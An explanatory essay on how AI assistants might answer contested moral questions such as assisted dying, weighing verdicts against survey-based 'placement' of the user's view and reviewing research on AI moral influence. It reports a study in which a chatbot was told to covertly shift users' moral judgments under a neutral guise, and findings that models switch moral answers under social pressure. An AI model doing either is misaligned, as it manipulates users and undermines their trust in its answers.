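# Showing Users Where Their Moral View Sits Instead of Giving a Verdict

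## What it means to show a user where their view sits

People ask AI assistants contested moral questions, on which informed people disagree and which no agreed fact would settle. An assistant can reply with a verdict on which answer is right, or with a placement, which shows the user where their view falls among the documented views of a named population. A placement is like a published opinion poll with the user's own answer marked on it. Voting advice applications do something similar for politics by comparing a voter's answers to a questionnaire with the positions of parties or candidates.

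### Five replies to one question

Suppose a user writes that they think it is wrong for a seriously ill patient to end their life with a doctor's help (assisted dying), and asks whether they are right. The assistant can reply in at least five ways, within any rules its maker has set, such as the framework for model behaviour in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

The shortest reply is a refusal: "I don't take positions on questions like this one." It teaches the user nothing about assisted dying. A refusal can also be less neutral than it looks when the assistant explains it. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) scores chatbot dialogues on six scales, including value neutrality. In its example of a top score for neutrality, the assistant declines because "value judgments are subjective". That is itself a position in moral philosophy, and a user who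 believes that assisted dying is simply wrong would reject it.

A verdict might be: "No, I think you're mistaken. A dying adult of sound mind may decide how to die, and a doctor who helps does nothing wrong." Another assistant might say yes just as flatly. A verdict answers the question the user asked, which none of the other four replies does, and this one includes a reason. But the user does not learn how many people disagree, or what they would say. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object to treating AI as an oracle on moral problems, because doing so presumes that we already know many things we are still working out. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people who hand their moral deliberation to a machine lose chances to get better at it. Both objections are arguments rather than findings, and a defender of verdicts can answer that people also learn to reason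 by hearing someone commit to a view and defend it.

In a balanced summary, the assistant sets out the main positions and the arguments for them: "Opponents say that doctors should never help to end a life, and that sick or disabled people may feel pressure to die. Supporters say that people may choose how to meet a death that is already near, and that doctors have a duty to relieve suffering." The user learns the reasons on both sides, but not how many people hold each position or where their own view sits among them. The summary also omits a position that many people hold, that the matter is not a moral one.

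A Socratic assistant asks users about their own view, with questions such as "What makes it wrong, in your view? Would you say the same of a patient who refuses a ventilator?" Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* proposes SocrAI, which would question users continuously so that they get better at evaluating their own moral beliefs. Users who think through the questions may find out what their view rests on, but they learn nothing about anyone else's. The choice of question can also favor one side, as the ventilator question favors permitting assisted dying. Wu and colleagues compared a Socratic persona with three others across five language models and six dilemmas. It had the highest average over the six scales, 5.95 out of 7, but its scores were uneven. When the researchers multiplied each average by a measure of balance, a persona that mixed questions, sympathy and analysis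 came first, with 5.36 against 4.60. A script supplied the user's side of every dialogue, so the study rated transcripts and did not measure effects on people.

A placement could read: "In May 2025, Pew Research Center asked 8,937 US adults about patients ending their lives with a doctor's help. Of these, 35% called it morally wrong, which is your view, 34% called it morally acceptable, and 29% said it isn't a moral issue. These numbers show how many people share your view, not whether it is right." The figures come from *About 6 in 10 Americans don't have moral objections to medical aid* (Leppert, 2026). The user learns the size of each group, including the one missing from the balanced summary, and which group they are in. They get no reasons and aren't told whether they are right. Someone who asked because a parent is dying may find the reply irrelevant.

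### The parts of a placement

The sample placement contains a question, a reference population, a measured distribution, the user's answer, and a statement that relates the answer to the distribution. Each part can be flawed independently of the others.

A user's placement depends partly on the question the poll asked. In May 2024, Gallup (2024) asked whether people found each item on a list "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether they thought it should be legal. For doctor-assisted suicide, 53% answered acceptable and 40% wrong. Pew offered a third answer, "not a moral issue", which 29% chose. It also left the word "suicide" out of its question. Leppert notes that opponents of the practice now often favour that word, while advocates speak of "death with dignity". The user in the example therefore agrees with 35% of Americans on Pew's question and 40% on Gallup's. The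 year between the polls may explain some of the gap, but a placement that omits the wording leaves out the rest of the explanation.

The reference population, the group whose views the assistant compares with the user's, affects the result far more. In the same Pew survey, 60% of White evangelical Protestants and 5% of atheists called assisted dying morally wrong. The share was 48% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 23% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Depending on the group it chose, an assistant could truthfully tell this user that most people agree with them or that almost nobody does.

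Someone has to measure the distribution of views by asking people. A language model can produce plausible percentages without a survey, and its own moral judgments are a poor substitute. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared human judgments of real-life dilemmas with an equal number of judgments by language models and found a systematic difference between the two distributions. Survey figures also carry error. In May 2026, Americans were nearly evenly split on doctor-assisted suicide, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. The sample was 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of plus or minus four percentage points, according to Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026). With a split that close, an assistant should not tell anyone that they are in the majority.

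A user's view can be compared with a survey's results only if it answers the question the survey asked. Someone who writes that assisted dying is wrong may mean that it is immoral or that the law should forbid it, and many people accept one of these claims without the other.

The relating statement can be a sentence, as in the sample, or a picture. Polis is an online tool in which participants vote on short statements and the software groups people who vote alike. Hypha's *Listening at Scale with Polis* describes how participants see themselves as a dot inside a blob of people who mostly share their opinions. The reference population is whoever took part, so the picture supports no claim about a country. *HearHere* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a news site where users write a comment on a political issue and then see it on a map among pro-liberal and pro-conservative comments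 from online communities. This is similar to placement but lacks a measured distribution, so users see which comments theirs resembles but not how many people agree. After three days of use, the 94 participants scored higher on average on questions about the value of diverse information, but those with high political interest and strong stances scored lower. The site also showed news articles with stance labels, so these results can't be attributed to the map alone.

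*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026), a collection of design ideas, suggests that seeing where they stand relative to others may help users reflect on their views and biases. It also warns that users might feel labelled or ranked.

### How many people think so, and who is right

"35% of US adults call assisted dying morally wrong" is a descriptive claim that a survey can show to be true or false, while "Assisted dying is morally wrong" is a moral claim. The user asked about the moral claim, but the placement gives them the descriptive one, so it matters whether they can infer an answer to the moral question from it.

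Polls alone cannot show whether assisted dying is wrong. Joseph Meaney, an ethicist at the National Catholic Bioethics Center quoted in Catholic World Report, said of Gallup's 2026 poll that "what is right is not necessarily popular". Only 35% of Americans call assisted dying wrong and 63% do not, but that shows it is not wrong only if whatever most Americans do not consider wrong is not wrong. No poll can establish that premise, because it is a moral claim too. Gallup's respondents went from 53% acceptable and 40% wrong in 2024 to a near-even split in 2026. If majority opinion settled the question, assisted dying would have gone from permissible to undecided in two years without any new argument on either side.

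Philosophers connect this gap with David Hume, who complained that moral writers move from "is" statements to "ought" statements without explaining the step. On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, Hume meant that no moral conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a thesis some philosophers call Hume's Law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that other interpreters read the passage more narrowly, and that some of them leave room for moral conclusions from probable arguments. Placement does not depend on which reading is correct. A person may well take wide agreement as some evidence about what is right, but this assumes that people tend to get such questions right, and that assumption needs its own defence.

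Showing users where their moral view sits does not commit a designer to moral relativism. A designer can believe that a moral question has one right answer and still choose to report how people divide on it. Metaethical relativism holds that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) separates this from descriptive relativism, the empirical thesis that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. It reports that philosophers generally agree the metaethical thesis does not follow directly from the descriptive one. Even a convinced relativist could not get a verdict from the Pew table without first saying which group counts, since White evangelicals and atheists live in the same country.

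But some users could take a three-way split of 35, 34 and 29 percent as a hint that nobody is right, because it looks a lot like an absence of consensus. The last two sentences of the sample placement are there for those users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews experiments in which many people treated moral questions as having one correct answer and a significant number did not. The same people often treated robbery differently from abortion in this respect. People were also more likely to think an issue had an objective answer when they perceived a consensus on it. That is a correlation, and it does not show that a table of percentages changes anyone's mind about moral truth.

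### Three senses of pluralism

Placement is easy to confuse with pluralistic alignment, a line of AI research that tries to build models that reflect the variety of human values instead of an average of them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "pluralistic".

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The balanced summary above is meant to be this kind of answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to answer like this,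 using reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a viewpoint the user requests. If the user asks what a Catholic bioethicist would say about assisted dying, the model should argue as one would, without caricature.

Distributional pluralism concerns proportions. For a question x and a population g, the model should give each answer y about as often as the people in g do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this as

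P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y and P_H is the share of people who give it. A model that matched Pew's adults would call assisted dying wrong in about 35% of its replies, acceptable in about 34%, and not a moral issue in about 29%.

This sense sounds most like placement because both can use the same survey table. But a distributionally pluralistic model samples a single verdict from the table for each user. With Pew's figures, two users who ask the same question would receive different answers about two times in three, and neither would see a percentage or know that another answer was possible. Such sampling is useful for simulating a population or piloting a survey, which are among the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. In a placement, the assistant shows every user the table itself, with the same 35, 34 and 29 percent, and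 only the marked answer differs. A model can therefore give accurate placements even if its own opinions are lopsided, as long as it takes the numbers from the survey.

One lesson from pluralistic alignment is that a placement should name the population it compares the user with. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one preferring option A by 80 to 20 and the other rejecting it by 80 to 20. A model that attributes each group's preferences to the other still matches the overall 50–50 split while misrepresenting both groups. A national figure can hide differences of this kind. Reporting figures for narrower groups can reveal them, but those figures are less certain because they rest on fewer respondents.

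### Four risks

The first risk is to autonomy, a person's capacity to form and revise their views for reasons they can examine and accept as their own. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that a chatbot's moral advice swayed people even when it came with no argument. Anchoring and conformity can also distort a user's judgment once a percentage is on the screen. Psychologists have long shown in experiments that a number seen beforehand pulls on later judgments whatever it stands for, and that people move toward a group's view because the group holds it. False balance means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence or agreement behind them is very unequal. Sorensen and colleagues see this danger in Overton-pluralistic replies and suggest stating the support for each answer, much as a placement does. Manipulation works by bypassing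 or misleading a person's reasoning, often unnoticed, and a neutral manner can conceal it. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a dialogue coach with a "neutral position" and to push each user's moral rating in a set direction without saying so.

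## When withholding a verdict serves the user, and when it does not

Withholding a verdict makes sense only if verdicts affect people in ways a designer should want to avoid. Experiments clearly show that verdicts change people's moral judgments. Whether that change harms anyone depends on how good the verdicts are and how much thought people give them, and the evidence on these points is more mixed.

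### How far a verdict moves people

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path, killing the stranger. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment in which Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,269 people this dilemma along with a piece of advice. The researchers varied whether the advice favored or opposed sacrificing the stranger, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser, which made eight conditions with about 160 people in each.

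Adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice did not make it more persuasive. With an argument, 70% of participants approved of the sacrifice after advice in favor and 27% after advice against, a gap of 43 percentage points. Without one, the figures were 77% and 23%, a gap of 54 points. People who believed the advice came from a human adviser were also no more likely to follow it when it included an argument.

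Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign that advice lets people settle on one of two terrible options without working through the problem. *Justification optional*, a later version of the paper, says more cautiously that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma". The results are also consistent with participants supplying the missing argument themselves, since the arguments on each side of the footbridge dilemma are short and obvious (five lives outweigh one, and you may not kill an innocent person).

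The experiment has other limits. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how far each recommendation moved people from the view they would have held without it. ChatGPT produced the advice in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and participants read a transcript instead of talking to the chatbot. Few people already have a settled opinion on the footbridge dilemma, while many do on abortion or assisted dying.

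The transcripts came from the same researchers' earlier experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), in which most participants did not notice that the advice had affected them. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% said it had not influenced their answers. But the answers they said they would have given without it still tended to agree with the advice they had read. The researchers suggested that future chatbots could decline moral questions or answer with several arguments and caveats.

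People seem to respond to human advice much as they do to AI advice. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as well on everyday dilemmas. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, also found across four studies that AI and human advice moved moral decisions about equally. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) surveyed 6,896 people in 12 countries, who also trusted human advisers more but still moved toward the AI's advice.

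These experiments mostly concern single pieces of advice. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied longer conversations. They set up two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever good they would do, and the other from utilitarian principles, which favor whatever brings the most well-being overall. They preregistered both studies in October 2024, publishing their plans before collecting data.

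To measure the effect, they used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm leads to the better outcome, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten it brings too little benefit, so both principles reject it. The standard formulas for separating a person's utilitarian inclination U from their deontological inclination D are

U = P(reject | no conflict) − P(reject | conflict)

D = P(reject | conflict) / (1 − U)

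where P is the share of dilemmas of each kind in which the person rejects the harmful act. Someone who rejects the act in nine of the ten dilemmas without a conflict and in six of the ten with one has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. A person who always follows the consequences has a U of 1, which makes D impossible to calculate. The researchers excluded the few participants who answered that way.

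In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all again alone. Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by a Cohen's d of 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Measured from people's starting points, about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained.

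The second study, of 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian inclination by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not brought up. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot, by raising deontological inclination, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. On a seven-point scale, the significant drops in agreement ranged from 0.22 points, for legalizing assisted dying among others, to 0.52 points, for abortion rights. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

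The evidence for the shifts in moral inclination is strong because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots. The policy results are less certain because they come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here that step is moral inclination, which researchers can't randomly assign. For assisted dying, the interval around the estimate only just excludes zero. Each participant also exchanged about 50 messages with a chatbot that always argued from the same principle. Ordinary assistants rarely argue so consistently, so a single verdict from one would probably have a smaller effect.

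### How steady the verdicts are

If a verdict depends on how the user phrases the question, two people with the same problem can receive opposite advice, and neither will find out.

News stories in 2025 reported that chatbots lean toward "no" on moral questions. The stories were based on *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared language models with people in several experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. They endorsed inaction more often than people did, and most also favored "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model with this bias could answer "no" to both "Is it acceptable for a doctor to help a patient die?" and "Is it wrong for a doctor to help a patient die?" In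 dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, this kind of rewording shifted answers by 4.6 percentage points for people and by between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, as 404 Media reported.

To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the one trained to be a chatbot but not in the one without that training. This suggests that the "no" is a by-product of making the model pleasant to talk to. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral judgments shifted even when they only relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

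The way a user tells the story can also change the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from the same forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers altered the posts and gave all the versions to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when a model judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, although two reviewers who checked 100 altered posts found that all of them kept the central conflict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts.

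Verdicts flipped most often where blame was unclear. Initial verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those that blamed the other person. Contested moral questions resemble the first kind of case, so models' verdicts are probably least stable on the questions where users most need to know how much to trust them.

Users can also pressure a model into changing its answer. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, two-option questions and told them that experts or most people favored one option. On factual questions, the models switched from a wrong answer to the right one 40% of the time and from a right answer to the wrong one 32% of the time. On moral questions, both figures were about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish helpful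 from harmful pressure on moral questions.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. If a model's answers bear no relation to the benchmark, pressure toward the benchmark's answers and pressure away from them should work about equally well. How often the models changed their answers is still informative, and it varied widely. Strong pressure made GPT-4o-mini give up 68% of the moral answers that matched the benchmark, compared with 10% for Llama-3.1-70B.

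A fourth weakness is that chatbots tend to favor policies already in force. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether to halt wind turbines while birds are migrating, which would give up 1% of the emissions that the turbines save. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already in force and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots recommended existing policies about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. Some preference for existing policies is sensible, since change has costs of its own. But a user who asks whether a trade-off is morally worth making would not expect the answer to depend so heavily on whether the policy already exists.

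Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Later ones may be steadier, but the evidence so far gives little reason to assume so. Wynes and colleagues found the same pattern in two models from 2026, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

None of this shows that inconsistent verdicts mislead users. Maier told Dolan that the team had studied only the advice, not how people react to it. The footbridge experiment did study reactions, and it shows that people follow advice in either direction. Together, the two kinds of study suggest that an accident of wording can decide what a user believes, but a single experiment that measured how wording changes the advice and how that advice changes users' beliefs would be better evidence.

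### What a borrowed moral belief lacks

Even if an assistant's verdicts were consistent and usually right, a user who adopted them might lose something. This concern comes from a long-running argument in philosophy about moral testimony, which means taking a moral belief on someone else's word. We readily take other people's word for train times and chemistry, but many philosophers find it strange to do the same about whether abortion is wrong, even if the other person is right.

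For the philosopher Alison Hills, the loss is one of understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and judge a similar case with a changed detail, but someone who has only another person's word for it can do neither. A user who believes that assisted dying is permissible because an assistant said so won't know what to think when the patient is depressed instead of terminally ill. They have lost some autonomy, because they hold the view without reasons of their own.

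The philosopher David Enoch defends deferring to others on moral questions. He argues that if an adviser judges some moral matter better than you do, following your own judgment exposes other people to a greater risk that you will wrong them. He considers your wish to work things out for yourself a weak excuse for imposing that risk. His argument is strong where its condition holds, but the condition is demanding because you need some way to tell that the adviser is more reliable. You can check a weather forecaster's past forecasts, but there is no similar record for contested moral questions because no agreed fact settles who was right.

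Like the philosophers, Landes and colleagues distinguish between being convinced by a model's reasons and deferring to the model. They argue that the first can help people grow morally, while the second can prevent or even reverse that growth. In one of their studies, neither the model's past performance nor its perceived trustworthiness affected how much it persuaded people. In another, the model defended its advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or none, and good reasons did not make the advice more persuasive. The footbridge result also suggests that people don't follow advice because of its reasons, since removing the reasons did not weaken its effect.

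Lyu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. The researchers take the persistence of the shifts as a sign that people had internalized the chatbot's arguments, and people who have understood a principle should still apply it two weeks later. But a habit of judging in a certain way, picked up over 20 rounds of practice, could last just as long. The researchers did not report asking participants to explain their judgments or answer the best objection to them, which would help separate understanding from habit.

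The evidence therefore supports the worry about deference, at least for short encounters. It does not support a special worry about machines, since people defer to human advisers in the same way. But a single AI model can advise a very large number of people, and any bias it has pushes them all in the same direction, whereas the biases of many human advisers partly cancel out.

The argument is also a problem for placement. If people in a dilemma will take any way out, they can use "most people call this acceptable" as easily as "this is acceptable", and they would then hold a moral belief because they were told that most people hold it. None of the experiments above compared verdicts with placements, so they give reasons to be wary of verdicts but don't show that placements work better.

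### The case for an adviser with a view

Someone who asks "Am I right?" is asking for advice, and it can be disrespectful to decide for them that they would be better off without it. We don't usually admire friends who never say what they think. A good adviser listens, takes a position, gives reasons for it and remains open to correction.

In the New York Times advice column The Ethicist, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law, tells readers what they ought to do. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared his advice with GPT-4's on 20 dilemmas from the column. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example to keep the style similar. In a 2023 pilot, laypeople, business students and a small expert panel of academics and clergy read both replies without knowing who had written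 them. They chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The expert panel chose it 55.5% of the time, but the panel was too small for this result to differ reliably from an even split.

The main study had 642 participants in three groups. People who had not yet seen advice preferred to hear from an AI in 27.4% of cases. Those who read both replies with their sources labelled chose the AI's as more useful in 46.8% of cases, and those who read them without labels did so in 53.7%. Meincke and colleagues infer that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. They also acknowledge that the first group chose whom they would rather ask, while the others chose which advice was more useful, so part of the increase may come from the wording. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice doesn't have this problem.

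The study shows that people find AI moral advice useful, which matters to a designer, but not that anyone judged or acted better afterwards. According to Terwiesch in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If Appiah is right, such advice may give users roughly the majority's view without telling them that it is the majority's.

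One detail of the Wharton study favors verdicts more directly. On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice chose the AI less often than people who had read no advice. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah gave clear directions on these dilemmas, while GPT-4 was more abstract. These dilemmas were also milder, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Four dilemmas are weak evidence, but they suggest that readers sometimes value being told what to do and think less of an adviser who is vague.

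A stated view is also easier to examine than a hidden one. If an assistant writes "I think assisted dying is permissible, because a competent adult may decide how to die", the user can ask whether competence is enough, or what happens when relatives apply pressure. An assistant that withholds its conclusion may still favor it in its choice of facts and emphasis, and this covert persuasion is harder to challenge. Stated views also help researchers. Cheung and colleagues could measure the bias toward "no" only because the models gave definite answers.

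Withholding a verdict can be evasive rather than neutral. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models a post with no instruction to judge it, 21% of the replies contained no verdict. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and the replies turned to practical advice and supportive remarks. The exact figures are uncertain because another model had to sort these free-form answers into categories, but the direction of the change is clear enough. In these conflicts, a reply without a judgment often amounted to reassurance for the narrator, possibly at the expense of the other person in the story.

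In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would gather relevant information and apply moral principles to it more consistently than people can. They modelled it on the "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows all the facts and is free of passion and self-interest. Unlike that judge, their adviser would start from the user's own principles. For example, it would tell a user who cares most about animal suffering which meal best fits that concern.

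This proposal avoids much of the objection from moral testimony, because users supply the values and rely on the adviser only for facts and inference, as people routinely rely on experts. It therefore defends a narrow kind of verdict, one that tells users what their principles imply. The adviser has less to offer users who ask whether those principles are right. The adviser would also have to be consistent, and the models in the studies above fall well short of that.

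Better testing might show when a model's advice deserves trust. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only ten tested whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within the range that thoughtful people could accept, and only three tested whether a model detects that it needs more information. Snoswell and colleagues argue that matching a reference answer is a poor test where reasonable people disagree. Noticing missing information is a large part of what a good human adviser does, and researchers have hardly begun to measure it in models.

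### Where each argument is strongest

The argument for withholding a verdict is strongest when people disagree about values more than facts and the user has time to think. Someone deciding how to vote on legalizing assisted dying, for example, may have weeks to think. They have no track record that could show the assistant judges the question better than they do, so Enoch's case for deference does not apply. Other voters are asking the same model, and any bias in its verdicts would move many of them in the same direction.

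The argument for a verdict is strongest when the user has to act soon and the answer depends mainly on facts or on values the user already holds. A nurse who must decide by morning whether to report a colleague for taking painkillers from the ward gains little from learning what other adults would do. An assistant can ask what she saw and whether patients are at risk, tell her that she should report it, and say what would change its answer. Grave wrongs also call for a verdict, because a table of percentages should not leave anyone wondering whether slavery was acceptable.

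Many requests fall between the voter's and the nurse's. For these, an assistant could test its verdict before giving it by answering the question in reverse and judging the story again as a third person would tell it. This should catch many unstable verdicts, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewording most easily flips a model's verdict in cases where its verdicts are already inconsistent. A verdict that passes could still be wrong, since a model can be consistently biased toward inaction. But if the verdict changes with the wording, the assistant has no settled view and should not present one to the user.

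## Deciding which moral questions should get this reply

An assistant that can give either a verdict or a placement has to choose between them for every question, often from a sentence or two. It can first separate the factual part of the question from the moral part, then check whether the moral part is contested, and by whom. Then it can work out whether the user wants an opinion on a policy, a judgment of someone's conduct, or help with a decision they face. Placements are most useful for contested questions about policy.

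### The three steps

To separate facts from values, the assistant can ask what both sides would still disagree about if they agreed on every fact. Some supporters of the death penalty believe that executions deter murder, and strong evidence against deterrence might change their minds. Others believe that murderers deserve to die, and no study of murder rates bears on that. The assistant should answer the question about deterrence from the evidence, and consider showing users where their view sits only for the question about what murderers deserve. Some questions are harder to split this way. Scientists can study whether a fetus feels pain at a given week, but no measurement would settle whether a fetus is a person, even though that also sounds like a scientific question.

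The second step excludes questions on which informed people agree, because listing positions would wrongly suggest a dispute. It requires the assistant to have a particular population in mind, since an issue that divides one country may be settled in another.

The third step matters because pollsters ask about general cases. People who ask about a policy want to know how a whole society should act, and learning how opinion in that society divides helps them. A parent who asks "Was I wrong to read my daughter's messages?" wants a judgment of what they did and why, and no survey covers that. The nearest survey question, perhaps about teenagers' privacy, would place the parent on an issue they did not raise. A user making a decision needs to know the options and their likely results, and may want help working out what they care about most.

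### Four questions

"Should assisted dying be legal?" has a large factual part. The assistant should report what researchers know about which patients qualify where the practice is already legal, what safeguards apply, and how often patients report feeling pressure. Wide moral disagreement remains after that. The user wants an opinion on a policy, so a placement fits, and the assistant should look for a survey question about the law rather than about morality. If the same user writes "My father has asked me to help him die", percentages are nearly useless. The user then needs to know that helping may be a crime, what palliative care could still do, and whom to talk to.

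"Was slavery wrong?" should get the answer yes. No missing fact would change that answer, and informed people do not dispute it. This exception for grave wrongs covers only that claim, not other questions about slavery. Whether a government should pay reparations to the descendants of enslaved people is a contested policy question, so a placement suits it. Whether a particular eighteenth-century slaveholder deserves as much blame as a modern trafficker is also open to argument, even though what both did was clearly wrong.

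Suppose a user asks, "Isn't it immoral to vaccinate children when vaccines cause autism?" This is worded as a moral question, but it rests almost entirely on a false factual claim. The assistant should say so and explain the evidence. Reporting what share of the public thinks vaccination is immoral would treat the claim as a matter of opinion. Once the user drops the claim, little is left to disagree about, except perhaps whether the state may require vaccination, which is a separate question the user can ask.

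The last user writes, "I'm eight weeks pregnant and I don't know whether to have an abortion. Would it be wrong?" The assistant should not give a placement here, even though the first two steps lead to one because the moral question is as contested as any. A poll on abortion in general doesn't reflect the user's health, relationships or beliefs, and a figure such as "most people in your country say yes" could feel like pressure from strangers. The user also has limited time, so a better reply gives the legal and medical options with their time limits and helps the user weigh what matters to them. For this purpose, doctors use decision aids that set out options and outcomes without recommending a choice. If the user then asks what other people think, the assistant can tell them.

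### The companies' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. When it describes several views, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely accepted and well supported by evidence they are. Where there is no moral ambiguity, as in the sample question of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality".

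These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the rule on moral questions, but both updates included small edits that the notes do not describe. OpenAI's models also do not always follow the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested the models with 596 prompts covering the text-based parts of the document and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates do not show how often the models follow this particular rule.

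Anthropic likewise asks its Claude models to give several perspectives where there is no consensus, both in their constitution and in its guidance on even-handedness. It tests for this with paired prompts from opposing sides.

Both companies have a version of the second step, but neither gives a test for sorting the hard cases. "Consensus" leaves open whose agreement counts and how much is enough. "Fundamental human rights violations" comes with two examples that nobody would dispute, but many contested questions are about which acts belong in that category. Opponents of abortion believe that it violates a right to life, and supporters of legal abortion believe that banning it violates the rights of women. Some human rights organizations put the death penalty in the same category as torture, while many governments use it. Giving each view attention according to how widely it is accepted raises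 a similar problem, because a view can be common in one country and rare in the next.

OpenAI's examples suggest that the third step matters too, although it is not part of the rule. When a user wonders whether a relationship is over, the approved reply helps them think back to when their feelings changed. Simply answering yes counts as a violation, because it decides for the user. But when a user asks whether it is okay to read erotica with their wife, the approved reply is "Yes, it's perfectly okay". Many religious people would disagree, so this is a verdict on a contested moral question. It may well be the right reply, since the couple's private life affects few other people and the user seems to want reassurance, but a designer could not predict it from the rule about euthanasia.

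Critics can object that such rules treat both sides alike. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child, or that banning it forces women to give birth, will not see a calm summary of both views as fair, because to them it puts a grave wrong on the same level as its opposite. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that the assistant "may remain neutral on topics some consider morally wrong or offensive", but argues that an assistant should help humanity and not shape it. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions instead of the company's own view of what is good for society, which it says would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

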